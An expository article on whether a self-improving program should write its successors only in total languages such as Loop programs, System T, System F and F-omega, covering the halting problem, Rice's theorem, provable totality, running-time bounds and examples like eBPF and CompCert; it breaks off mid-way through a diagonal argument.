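# Restricting a self-improving program's successors to languages in which every program halts

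## Self-improving programs, halting and restricted languages

A self-improving program is one that writes a program meant to replace it. Call the current program p and its successor q. After the handover, p can no longer correct mistakes, so any check on q has to happen before then. Most importantly, q should halt with an answer on every input, and the answers should be right. Suppose p sorts lists and has written q, which looks like a faster sorting program. Running q on a thousand lists shows only that it sorts those lists. On some other list, q might loop forever or return the items in the wrong order.

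The Gödel machine is a well-known design for such a program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as an ordinary problem-solving program combined with a proof searcher. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after the searcher has proved that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. As a result, the machine cannot make improvements whose benefit it cannot prove.

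Computability theory limits any check of this kind. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program halts, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program does. Both theorems concern arbitrary programs, so p might avoid these limits by writing its successors only in a language where every program halts. A program that halts with an answer on every input is total, and a language that accepts only such programs is a total language. Ordinary programming languages are universal, which means they can express every computable function, and they necessarily admit programs that never halt. The available total languages range from Loop programs, a language with five instructions, to System T, System F and System F-omega, three calculi from logic.

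### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one program that takes any program i and any input n and determines in finite time whether i halts on n. Running i on n does not solve the problem, because although the run will confirm that i halts if it does, no one can tell from an unfinished run alone whether i will ever halt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves that no such program exists, roughly as follows. Suppose H is such a program. We can number all programs, so that one program can take another's number as input, and use H to build a new program G. On input x, G runs H to check whether program x halts on input x. If H outputs yes, G goes into an endless loop. If H outputs no, G returns 0. G is itself a program, so it has a number, j. If G halts on input j, then H output no, which means that G does not halt on j. If G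 does not halt on j, then H output yes, which means that G does halt on j. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

A self-improver must determine whether q halts on every input, not just one. A variant of the same argument shows that no program can decide this either.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, such as returning 0 on every input, and not on its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide which ones have it. To prove this, we can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, since otherwise the same argument works for the opposite property. Some program A has the property. For any program i, we can write a program C that on input y first runs i on input i, discards the result, and then runs A on y. If i halts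 on i, C computes the same function as A and so has the property. If i does not halt on i, C loops forever on every input and so lacks the property. A decider for the property would therefore settle, for every i, whether i halts on its own number, which the argument about G has already ruled out.

"Sorts every list correctly" is a property of this kind, so no general test exists for whether q has it, which is the most important thing for p to check.

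Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, restate the difficulty for self-improvement directly. In their model a gate V, which is a program that always halts, takes the pair (p, q) and accepts or rejects the update. A score J measures how good a program is. In the simplest version J is 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them, and no gate is both. The proof takes a p with score 0 and builds a q that contains the gate. On input 0, q computes V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. An accepted q is therefore no improvement, and a rejected q is one. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

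Moser and colleagues say that, for the gate alone, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their version adds an explicit bad candidate and makes precise what the Gödel machine gives up. A gate that rejects everything is trivially sound. A gate that demands a proof in some fixed sound system is also sound and more useful, but for the simple score above, every such gate misses infinitely many improvements.

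All these results are about tests that must work for arbitrary programs. In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, warned against reading more into such theorems: a problem can be undecidable in general while algorithms handle the cases people care about. It helps to look at where the proofs get their force. G must be able to loop forever, and so must C. Nobody can write either program in a total language, so neither proof goes through there as it stands. (The conclusion may still hold for some other reason, and for many properties it does.)

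The bad candidate of Moser and colleagues, by contrast, halts on input 0 whenever the gate does, but a total language still excludes it. If p and q both belong to such a language, a correct gate for the simple score can run each on 0 and compare the results. Since this gate is never wrong, the language cannot contain a q that contradicts it, so it cannot express a q with the gate inside it. This previews the diagonal argument against total languages that interpret themselves. Moser and colleagues mention restricted update languages as one of several intermediate regimes and leave open which restriction restores which guarantee.

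### Halting, membership and behaviour

Three desirable properties of a restricted class of programs are easily confused: every program in the class halts, an algorithm can decide whether a program belongs to the class, and an algorithm can decide what the programs in the class do.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program in a universal language halts on every input. Turner (2006) points out in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that no algorithm can even list all and only the functions computed by the programs that do. Restricting successors to this class of programs is therefore useless as a rule, because it amounts to telling p to write only programs that halt, with no means of checking whether q complies.

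The class of all syntactically correct programs in the same language has the opposite problem. A parser can quickly check whether a program belongs to the class, but many programs in it never halt.

In a total language, every program halts and membership is decidable. A parser or type checker can accept or reject the text of q, and any program it accepts will halt. This is useful to a self-improver because it can establish halting by checking a program's text, without analysing the computation.

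Even if q is guaranteed to halt and p can decide whether q belongs to the language, p cannot always decide how q behaves. It can find out what q does on any single input by running q until it halts. But a requirement like "q sorts every list" covers infinitely many inputs, so p cannot test them all. This limit applies even to very simple languages in which every program halts. Meyer and Ritchie proved, for instance, that no algorithm finds every possible improvement in the code of a Loop program.

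### Loop programs and primitive recursion

A Loop program works on registers, each holding a non-negative integer of any size. Its instructions are of five types:

- X = Y copies the number in Y into X and leaves Y as it was.
- X = X + 1 adds one to X.
- X = 0 sets X to zero.
- LOOP X starts a block of instructions to repeat.
- END closes that block.

Any register names may stand in for X and Y. Here is a complete program, which doubles the number in X:

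```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

This loop halts even though X grows on every pass. Meyer and Ritchie define LOOP so that the number in X when the loop starts fixes the number of repetitions, and later changes to X do not alter it. If X starts at 3, the middle line runs three times and X ends at 6. In a language that compared a counter with the current value of X before each pass, the same loop would never end.

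The rule works in the other direction too, as their program for subtraction shows:

```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

If X starts at 3, the inner loop makes three passes, even though the first pass sets X to 0. The second pass sets X to 1 and the third sets it to 2, so one run of the inner loop lowers X by one. The outer loop repeats this Y times, so the program computes X minus Y, or 0 if Y is larger than X.

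Every Loop program halts, as we can show by working outwards from the innermost loops. Each instruction other than a loop takes one step. A loop runs its body a fixed, finite number of times, so if the body always halts, the loop does too. The same reasoning then applies to any loop around it, at any depth. It is just as simple to check whether a program is written in Loop. Each line must be one of the five instructions, and every LOOP must pair with an END, like brackets in arithmetic.

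Meyer and Ritchie list addition, multiplication, exponentiation and the x-th prime number among the functions that Loop programs compute, and remark that it takes a fairly careful analysis to find a computable function that Loop programs cannot compute. They also prove that Loop programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, a class that logicians had studied for decades before the language existed.

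Primitive recursion defines a function h by giving its value at 0 and a rule that leads from each value to the next. With one extra argument x, the scheme is

h(x, 0) = f(x)

h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

where f and g are functions already in the class. The starting stock consists of zero, the successor function s(x) = x + 1, and the functions that pick out one of their arguments. Besides primitive recursion, the class allows composition, which feeds the results of some functions into another. Addition is the standard example:

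add(x, 0) = x

add(x, y + 1) = s(add(x, y))

We compute add(2, 3) by applying the second line three times, which gives s(s(s(add(2, 0)))), and then the first line, which gives s(s(s(2))), or 5. The Loop program for the same function is LOOP Y, X = X + 1, END. The argument y, like the register that LOOP reads, fixes in advance how often the step repeats.

Multiplication repeats addition, exponentiation repeats multiplication, and the sequence goes on without end, each function growing faster than the one before. Every function in the sequence is primitive recursive. A version of the Ackermann function takes the position in the sequence as one of its inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this function outgrows every member of the sequence and is not primitive recursive. It is still computable and total, so Loop programs cannot compute some functions that a self-improver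 could safely have used.

### Typed lambda calculus and strong normalization

The other total languages descend from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. The term λx.M stands for the function that takes an argument x and returns M. *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (Selinger, 2008) starts with the example (λx.x²)(5), where substituting 5 for x in the body gives 5², or 25. The pure calculus has no built-in numbers or squaring, only variables, applications of one term to another, and functions of the form λx.M. Computation consists of substituting arguments into function bodies. It halts when no such substitution remains, and the resulting term is called a normal form.

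Some terms never get there. The smallest example applies a self-applying function to itself:

Ω = (λx.x x)(λx.x x)

Substituting the argument for x in the body produces Ω again, so the computation never ends. For some other terms, whether the computation ends depends on the order of the steps. For example, the function λx.y ignores its argument and returns y. If we apply it to Ω and take the outer step first, the computation ends at once with y, but if we try to finish reducing the argument first, it never ends. A term is strongly normalizing if no order of steps goes on forever, and a calculus is strongly normalizing if all its terms are.

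Types do this by restricting which applications count as terms. In the simply typed lambda calculus, every term has a type. There are some base types, and a function from type A to type B has the type A → B. A term M can be applied to a term N only if M has a type A → B and N has type A.

The term x x cannot be given a type. As the argument, x must have some type A, and as the function, it must have type A → B. A would then have to be identical to A → B, which is impossible for a finite type because A → B contains A as a proper part. The checker therefore rejects x x, and with it λx.x x and Ω. Selinger notes that the rule even excludes f(f) where f is the identity function, although in the untyped calculus that application harmlessly returns f. To guarantee halting, total languages typically reject some programs that would have halted.

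Every term of the simply typed calculus is strongly normalizing, largely because the calculus bans self-application. The untyped calculus gets general recursion from a term Y, where Y F converts to F(Y F) for any F. Y depends on self-application, so typing removes it. Turner observes that designers of typed calculi can then either put Y back as a primitive constant with its own type or leave it out. Putting it back restores universality and keeps type checking decidable, but it also allows endless computations again. If they leave it out, every term has a normal form. A type checker on its own therefore does not guarantee halting, and a self-improver that relied on one would have to make sure that the language offers no other route to general recursion.

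The simply typed calculus is too weak for most purposes. Saurin (2022), in *Gödel's System T*, says it has good properties but poor expressiveness, which is why there are stronger systems.

### Systems T, F and F-omega

System T, due to Kurt Gödel, adds natural numbers and primitive recursion to the simply typed calculus. Harper (2008), in *A Programming Problem*, gives a compact syntax, with a type nat, a constant z for zero, s(e) for the successor of e, and a recursor, rec. The doubling function looks like this:

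λn:nat. rec(n; z; u.v. s(s(v)))

The recursor recurses on n. When n is zero, it returns z. Otherwise it returns s(s(v)), where v is the result for n − 1. The variable u stands for n − 1 itself, which doubling does not need. On input 2, the term reduces to s(s(s(s(z)))), which is 4.

If rec could only return results of type nat, it would just be primitive recursion. In System T it can also return functions, which makes the language much more expressive. The Ackermann function is an example. Let A₀ be the successor function, and let Aₘ₊₁ be the function that takes n and applies Aₘ repeatedly, n + 1 times in all, starting from 1. This is a primitive recursion on m, except that each stage yields a function instead of a number. System T can compute the function that takes m and n to Aₘ(n), but Loop programs cannot.

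Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a practical language based on the same idea, in which a function may call itself only on a component of its input. A function on trees, for example, may call itself on the two subtrees. A compiler can enforce this rule from the program's text alone. Allowing functions to return other functions makes the language at least as powerful as System T.

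System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds discovered independently in the early 1970s, extends the simply typed calculus in a different direction. It lets a term take a type as an argument. The simply typed calculus needs a separate identity function for each type. System F has one for all of them:

Λα. λx:α. x, of type ∀α. α → α

The capital Λ marks an argument that is a type. Applied to the type nat, this term becomes the identity on numbers. Applied to its own type, ∀α. α → α, it becomes a function that accepts the polymorphic identity itself as an argument. System F therefore allows a limited form of self-application again, but it is still strongly normalizing. Numbers and truth values don't have to be built in, because terms can encode them. For instance, "true" is the term that takes a type and two values of that type and returns the first value.

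Whether membership in System F is decidable depends on whether programs include type annotations. Turner lists decidable type checking as a property of the version with explicit annotations. If annotations are missing, the checker must infer the types, and according to *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), type inference for System F is undecidable. A self-improving program that writes its successors in System F should therefore include the annotations.

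System F-omega, also Girard's, adds functions from types to types. "List of" is such a function: applied to nat, it gives the type of lists of numbers. A term can take one as an argument:

ΛF. Λα. λx:F α. x, of type ∀F. ∀α. F α → F α

Here F ranges over functions from types to types, and α ranges over types. If F is "list of" and α is nat, the term is the identity function on lists of numbers. F-omega is also strongly normalizing.

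### Peano arithmetic and provable totality

Logicians measure the reach of these systems by comparing them with formal theories. A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and inference rules, all explicit enough for a program to check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and include induction: if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, which means its statements can refer to all numbers but not to all sets of numbers. Second-order arithmetic allows both and proves more.

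A function is provably total in a theory if some program computes it and the theory proves that this program halts on every input. Addition is an easy example. A program that computes x + y by repeatedly adding 1 to x halts when y is 0, and if it halts for y, it also halts for y + 1, which takes one more step. By induction, it halts on every input.

Under that definition, a function can be provably total even if some programs that compute it cannot be proved to halt on every input. Suppose a program, on input n, looks through the first n proofs of Peano arithmetic, loops forever if one of them proves 0 = 1, and otherwise returns 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program halts on every input and computes the constant function 0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program always halts, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent theory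 of this kind can do. The function is still provably total, because a one-line program that returns 0 also computes it, and Peano arithmetic can prove that this program halts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle, a close relative of Gödel's limit, as formal barriers to recursive self-improvement. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so a program reasoning within it cannot fully certify a successor that relies on the same system.

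Gödel showed that the numerical functions System T can express are exactly those provably total in first-order arithmetic, and Girard proved the same match between System F and second-order arithmetic. (Harper states both results for the versions of arithmetic without proof by contradiction, which have the same provably total functions.) F-omega corresponds in the same way to higher-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of sets, and so on upwards.

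If a self-improver is restricted to System T, the language still has a program for every function that Peano arithmetic can prove total, though it may not be the program the self-improver would have picked. Turner's 1995 proposal rests on this result, but Turner treated the question of which algorithms such a language can express as separate and open. For example, quicksort breaks the rule on recursive calls, while a tree-based sort that makes the same comparisons follows it.

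## The case for keeping successors to programs that always halt

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a check that works on every program. Supporters of restriction reply that a self-improver doesn't need such a check, because it controls how it writes its successor. If a program p builds its successor q from parts that provably halt, and joins them only in ways that preserve halting, then p can establish that q halts without analysing what q does.

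Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that AI systems should be built so that they always halt. They want safety guarantees to come from a system's architecture, because no procedure can establish them afterwards for an arbitrary model. Their argument is about AI models in general, but it also applies to a self-improving program's successors.

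### Systems built from proved parts

The argument starts with a judge function J, which returns true if an output o is an acceptable response to an input i. For a sorting program, J could check that o contains the same items as i in ascending order. For an AI system, J would have to capture human values and preferences, which is much harder. Melo and colleagues set that problem aside and assume that a computable J exists. Even then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for arbitrary models whether their outputs satisfy J on every input.

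One proposal is to build only models known in advance to have the desired property. The builder starts with a finite set of models that provably have the property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system built by applying these operations finitely many times also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, an algorithm can list them, and the record of how a system was built proves that it belongs among them.

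Loop programs fit this pattern. The property is halting, the stock is the assignment instructions, and the operations are sequencing and LOOP. Melo and colleagues use neural networks as their example. A single layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations, so it always halts. A finite stack of layers performs more operations, but the number is still fixed, so it halts too.

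The builder needs to prove separately that each property is preserved. Running one program on the output of another preserves halting, but it can destroy other properties. Suppose J accepts an output if it exceeds the input by at most 10. A program that adds 10 to its input satisfies J on every input, but running two copies in a row adds 20 and fails J on every input.

For properties like this, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. The system runs the model on i, obtains o and computes J(i, o). If o passes, the system returns it, and otherwise it returns a substitute known to pass for that input. The final output therefore always satisfies J, however the model works inside. Their example is a classifier that should output the probability that an image shows a cat. The raw network might output 1.3, so a last step forces the number into the range from 0 to 1.

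The filter is particularly useful to a self-improver that still has its old method. Suppose q contains a new, fast sorting routine that p cannot prove correct. The filter checks whether the routine's output is sorted and contains the same items as the input. If either check fails, the filter runs p's old routine and returns its result. The combined program sorts every list correctly, and p only has to prove that the new routine halts. Without that proof, the new routine might loop forever on some list, in which case the filter would have no output to check and would never run the old routine.

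The filter also requires that J halt and that there be a way to compute an approved substitute. Sorting easily meets both conditions, since checking that a list is sorted is quicker than sorting it. Many tasks don't have a judge like that, and Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main practical difficulty. They add that the substitute may make the system less accurate. The guarantee also depends on how good J is, because, as they point out, the same construction can alter the outputs of any halting program for the worse and so produce a provably misaligned system.

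They compare the filter with Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that detect and block harmful outputs from language models. There is no proof that a trained filter catches every bad output. If one served as J, the system would provably satisfy that filter, but this might not be what its developers wanted.

Repetition without a limit breaks the guarantee. A single call to a language model halts because developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model has not produced its end marker. An agent program may call the model over and over until the model reports that the task is finished, and that could take forever. Melo and colleagues would add a global execution counter, or build the limit into the system's objective:

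U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t and eventually exceeds every possible reward. For example, if no state has a reward above 100 and the penalty after t hours is eᵗ, U is negative in every state after about 4.6 hours. This penalty is a weaker safeguard than restricting the language, because it only makes continuing to run unattractive, and the system halts only if it acts on the formula and is able to stop. A LOOP instruction ends after its fixed number of passes, whatever the program's objective.

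### Running time from the text of a program

A restricted language can provide a limit on a program's running time as well as a guarantee that it halts. In a universal language, no algorithm can supply such a limit for every computation that halts. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running a program up to its limit and checking whether it had finished. For Loop programs, however, Meyer and Ritchie derive a limit from only two features of the program's text, the number of instructions and how deeply its loops are nested.

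They measure running time by counting the assignment instructions that the program executes, and ignore LOOP and END. (Their main results also hold for many other ways of counting.) A Loop program can compute its own running time on this measure. It is enough to choose an unused register T and insert T = T + 1 after every assignment. Meyer and Ritchie point out that this isn't much of an answer, since it amounts to predicting that the program will run as long as it runs. They wanted limits in terms of simple, familiar functions, so they defined a sequence of bounding functions:

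f₀(x) = x + 1 if x is 0 or 1, and x + 2 otherwise

fₙ₊₁(x) = the result of applying fₙ x times, starting from 1

For x above 0, f₁(x) is 2x. f₂(x) starts from 1 and doubles x times, which gives 2ˣ. f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below.

| x | f₁(x) | f₂(x) | f₃(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 2^65,536 |

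By the Bounding Theorem, if a program has k instructions and loops nested at most n deep, its running time is at most the result of k applications of fₙ to the largest number initially in its registers.

Take this program:

```
LOOP Y
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

The inner loop doubles X, as in the earlier example, and the outer loop repeats the doubling Y times. If X starts at x and Y at y, X ends at x times 2ʸ. With x = 3 and y = 4, X goes from 3 to 6, 12, 24 and 48. The program increases X in steps of 1, so it makes 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 45 increments.

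The program has five instructions, nests its loops two deep and starts with 4 as its largest number. The true answer is 45, but the theorem's limit is f₂ applied five times to 4. The first three applications give 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, and two more applications follow.

The limit is so loose because it doesn't depend on what the instructions inside the loops do. If we replace the middle line with Z = Z + 1, the program no longer changes the register that controls the inner loop. It now multiplies x by y, and makes 12 increments on the same inputs. It still has five instructions and a nesting depth of two, so its limit is the same as that of the original program, whose running time grows exponentially.

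For programs without nested loops, the limit is more reasonable. Applying f₁ k times multiplies the largest input by 2ᵏ, so the limit for the three-line doubling program is 8x, while its actual running time is x. But such programs can do very little. They cannot even multiply, because squaring m means raising a register from m to m², and no program can do that in at most 2ᵏm steps once m is large enough.

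Meyer and Ritchie acknowledge that their limits have no practical value. They remark that a program whose running time has no limit smaller than f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, since for inputs larger than two it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way. A self-improver could not use these limits to predict when q will finish. It would have to analyse q's particular loops, which is often possible because each loop's number of passes is in a register when the loop starts. For the program above, this gives the exact running time, x(2ʸ − 1).

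The theorem is more useful for showing which functions a Loop program can compute. Meyer and Ritchie prove that, for n of at least 2, if some Loop program computes a function in a number of steps bounded by fₙ applied a fixed number of times, then a program with loops nested n deep can compute it too. Their proof rewrites the original program as one big loop that repeats T times. The loop's body contains a copy of every original instruction, each with a flag. An instruction takes effect only if its flag is on, and it then turns on the flag of the next instruction to run. Each pass carries out at least one step of the original program, so the new program finishes the computation if T is large enough.

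The same construction works for programs in ordinary languages, including those with jumps and open-ended loops. It only requires a Loop program that computes a large enough T in advance. If a program in any language finishes within a primitive recursive number of steps, the function it computes is primitive recursive.

### How much computing power is lost

*Subrecursive Programming Languages* (Constable and Borodin, 1972) reports the thesis that all functions used in practice are primitive recursive. This is plausible because, by the rewriting argument, any program for a function that is not primitive recursive needs more than f₃(x) steps on infinitely many inputs, and the same is true of f₇(x). Since f₃(5) already has 19,729 digits, nobody could wait for those answers. If a self-improving program's successors must finish in a reasonable time, the program loses very little by giving up such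 functions.

The thesis is about functions that give an answer on every input, so it leaves out open-ended search. The Gödel machine's proof searcher, for instance, may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. In a total language, such a searcher has to either work with a limit or produce its results as an endless stream, which Turner handles with a separate kind of data called codata.

Turner argued in 1995 that language designers have to choose between security and universality. A secure language admits only programs that halt, while a universal one admits all programs that halt but also "silly programs which fail to terminate", with no general way to tell them apart. Designers chose universality at the start of electronic computing, and Turner suggested that it might be time to reconsider. In 2006 Turner added that a language can be powerful without being universal.

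One of the proposal's three rules allows a function to call itself only on a component of its input. This rule alone would not ensure that every program halts with an answer.

Another rule requires every basic operation to return a result on every input. Division by zero needs a conventional value, so Turner sets 0/0 to 0. The first element of an empty list is harder to define, because no single value would fit lists of every type. Turner suggests either that the caller supply a value to return when the list is empty, or that the result type include a separate case for "no element". A self-improver needs this rule because a successor that crashes is as useless as one that loops forever.

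The remaining rule concerns data types that refer to themselves. A tree may contain smaller trees, but a type may not contain functions that take that same type as input. Turner's example of a forbidden type is this:

data silly = Silly (silly → nat)

A value of this type is a function from silly to numbers with the label Silly attached. Suppose we define f by f (Silly g) = g (Silly g). This definition contains no recursive call, so the rule on recursion allows it. But f (Silly f) then reduces to f (Silly f), and the computation never ends. The type allows the same self-application that makes Ω loop in the untyped lambda calculus. Banning such types prevents this kind of loop, and a compiler can check all three rules from a program's text.

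Total languages also make proofs about programs simpler, which helps a self-improver that has to prove its changes correct. In an ordinary functional language, even e − e = 0 can fail, since e might be a computation that never returns a number. Induction over the natural numbers needs an extra case for the same reason. In a total language, e always has a value and the usual rules of mathematics apply. The order of evaluation also doesn't affect the result, so a self-improver could reorder computations or run them in parallel without first proving that the change is harmless. Turner argued in *Total Functional Programming* (2004) that partial functions compromise functional programming more than people commonly recognise.

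Turner estimated in 1995 that around 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already satisfy the recursion rule, but this was an impression from studying examples, not a count. Turner also conjectured that, with practice, programmers could rewrite the rest without making them slower, usually by adding an intermediate data structure.

Turner's example of such a rewrite is fast exponentiation. The usual method for xⁿ returns 1 when n is 0. Otherwise it squares x, halves n (rounding down) and calls itself on the two results. If n was odd, it also multiplies the answer by the original x.

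The number n/2 is smaller than n, but it isn't a component of n in the sense the rule requires, because the immediate component of a number in Turner's language is the number one below it. The rewritten version converts n to a list of binary digits, lowest first, and then works along the list. It multiplies the current power of x into the result wherever the digit is 1, and squares that power after each digit. For n = 13, the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, and the result is x · x⁴ · x⁸ = x¹³. Each recursive call is on the rest of the list, so the compiler accepts the program, and the number of multiplications is the same as in the original. The language has to provide the conversion to binary as a built-in function.

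Turner found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor harder to express naturally. It replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder when a is divided by b, and stops when the second number reaches 0. The remainder is always smaller than b, but no syntactic rule can detect this. For such cases, Turner's 1995 paper offers a "sledge-hammer approach", which gives the function an extra number that starts at an upper limit on how many calls the algorithm needs and counts down with each call. In Euclid's algorithm the second number falls with each call, so there are at most b further calls and b can be the starting value. Turner admits that this approach is inelegant, but it works for any algorithm whose running time has a computable limit.

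### The ladder of provably total functions

For a self-improver that accepts only what it can prove, there is a stronger argument than Turner's estimate. It rests on the match between languages and formal theories described earlier, which forms a ladder:

| Language | Functions it computes |
|---|---|
| System T | those that Peano arithmetic proves total |
| System F | those that second-order arithmetic proves total |
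| System F-omega | those that higher-order arithmetic proves total |

Suppose p works like a Gödel machine, uses Peano arithmetic as its theory and requires a proof that q halts on every input. Every function computed by an acceptable q is then provably total in Peano arithmetic. System T can express all such functions, so p loses none by writing its successors only in System T. The same holds for second-order arithmetic and System F. A universal language can express more functions, but p could never prove that the programs for them halt on every input.

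Each program in these languages also has a proof that it halts. The textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* describes every program in T as coming "equipped" with a termination proof, because primitive recursion follows the structure of the natural numbers. Each recursive call lowers the recursor's argument by one, and the recursion ends at zero.

Saurin's *Expressiveness of System F* (2024) proves both directions for System F. To show that second-order arithmetic can prove each program total, Saurin uses the fact that any one program involves only finitely many types. For each of these types, the theory can define what it means for a term to be well behaved, in a sense that implies halting, and it can then prove that the program is well behaved. A single proof for all programs would have to handle all types at once, which second-order arithmetic is too weak to do. So p could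 prove in this theory that any given System F successor halts, but not that all of them do.

The other direction turns a proof of totality into a program. Such a proof establishes that for every input n there is a number y recording a finished computation. Proofs in ordinary mathematics often argue by contradiction, which may show that y exists without showing how to find it. The conversion goes in stages:

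1. Transform the proof into one that avoids arguing by contradiction. A theorem guarantees that this is possible for statements of the kind "this program halts on every input".
2. Express "is a natural number" as a condition in second-order logic, so that induction follows from the definition and no longer needs a separate axiom.
3. Read the resulting proof as a typed program. A proof that A implies B becomes a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B.
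4. Erase the parts of the types that mention particular numbers. What remains is a System F program, which takes n and computes y, and the function's value can be read from y.

A self-improver with a halting proof could therefore mechanically derive from it a System F program that computes the same function as the original, but perhaps by a different method. Girard (1972), in *Interprétation fonctionnelle et élimination des coupures de l’arithmétique d’ordre supérieur*, opens with an example that shows how different two methods of computing the same function can be. One program takes four numbers x, y, z and n and returns 1 if they form a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Otherwise, it returns 0. A second program ignores its inputs and returns 0. When Girard wrote, nobody knew whether the two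 computed the same function. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that they do, but the first still has to calculate large powers and the second doesn't, a difference that may matter a great deal to a self-improver.

The ladder also extends far beyond what ordinary calculation requires. System T can already express functions that no physical computer could finish computing except on the smallest inputs. *An Elementary Fragment of Second-Order Lambda Calculus*, a paper on languages that match realistic limits on computing resources, describes the full strength of System F as far beyond anything reasonable for that purpose. For everyday functions, the main advantage of the higher systems is that they allow more ways to write the same function.

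### Working examples

Several widely used systems already have restrictions of this kind. eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the running Linux kernel, may be the closest to a self-improver checking its successor. An endless loop in the kernel could freeze the machine, so before a program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code and rejects the program if it can't establish that every path ends. The verifier also checks for other problems, such as reading memory that the program shouldn't.

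Early versions of the Linux verifier rejected all loops, so programmers had to write out a loop's body once for each time it should run. Since version 5.3, released in 2019, Linux has accepted loops that the verifier can follow to their end. For privileged users, the verifier stops after examining a million instructions, a limit introduced in version 5.2. It therefore rejects some programs that would halt, as total languages do.

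Linux 5.17, released in 2022, added a function that works much like the loops in Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP language. A program passes it a piece of code and a number of repetitions, up to 2²³, or about 8.4 million. The verifier doesn't need to follow each repetition, because the number is fixed at the start. But the function shares the weakness of the Bounding Theorem, because a fixed limit can still be very large. Two nested loops can make 2⁴⁶ passes, or about 70 trillion. At a billionth of a second per pass, they would take almost 20 hours, which is much too long for a kernel that is waiting for the program to finish.

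eBPF programs are usually small, so they are weak evidence that a total language suffices for complicated software. Verified compilers are better evidence. CompCert, a compiler for the C language by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is written mostly in the language of the Coq proof assistant, now called Rocq. Coq accepts a recursive function only if each call is on a component of the input, as in Turner's rule, or if the programmer supplies some other proof that the recursion ends. Coq needs this restriction because it treats proofs as programs, and a program that loops forever could pass as a proof of any statement.

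CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used about six CPU-years to test it on randomly generated programs. They found wrong code from every compiler they tested except the version of CompCert then in development. This result is due more to the correctness proof than to the guarantee of halting, but it shows that a restricted language is good enough for a serious compiler. The restriction does not cover all of CompCert. Some difficult steps, such as assigning variables to processor registers, run in ordinary code outside Coq, and a verified checker then examines the result. The filter of Melo and colleagues is similar, except that CompCert reports an error when the check fails and does not guarantee that the outside code will halt.

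CakeML is a compiler for a version of the functional language ML. Its developers wrote it as a function in the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, where they had to prove that its recursive definitions terminate. In *CakeML*, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) describe how they ran the compiler inside the logic on its own source code. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof that the machine code does what the original function does. ML is a universal language, so the programs that CakeML compiles may loop forever, but the compiler still halts because it translates them without running them. A self-improver does some of the same kind of work, since it also reads and writes programs. But people designed CakeML and guided its proofs over several years, while a self-improver would have to find both the improvements and the proofs by itself.

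## The case against restriction and the diagonal argument

A compiler like CakeML only translates programs, but an interpreter runs them. If a language is total, meaning that every program in it halts, and its programs are also ordinary data such as numbers or text, then no program in the language can run all the others. The restriction therefore excludes an interpreter for the whole language, even though that interpreter would always halt, since everything it runs halts.

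In *on termination* (2003), a message to a mailing list for users of the programming language Haskell, Conor McBride objected that "any total language misses some total programs". McBride wanted a rule that would keep both the Haskell compiler and the code it writes automatically from looping. The existing rules were either much too cautious or much too liberal, and the theorem implied that no rule could be the most general one. Harper raised the same objection in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) as part of a case for universal languages. But McBride favoured total languages, and in the same message described the benefits of a total part of Haskell, even though it could not contain every total program.

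### The diagonal theorem

Let L be a total language for computing with numbers. A computer stores the text of each program in L as a binary number, called the program's code. An evaluator for L is a function u(x, y) that gives the output of the program with code x on input y, or 0 if x is not the code of a program.

Since every program in L halts, u(x, y), the output of program x on input y, is defined for every x and y. A program in a universal language can compute u by running x on y, but by the theorem, no program in L can.

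Suppose L does contain a program for u. If L can also add one to a result, it contains this program:

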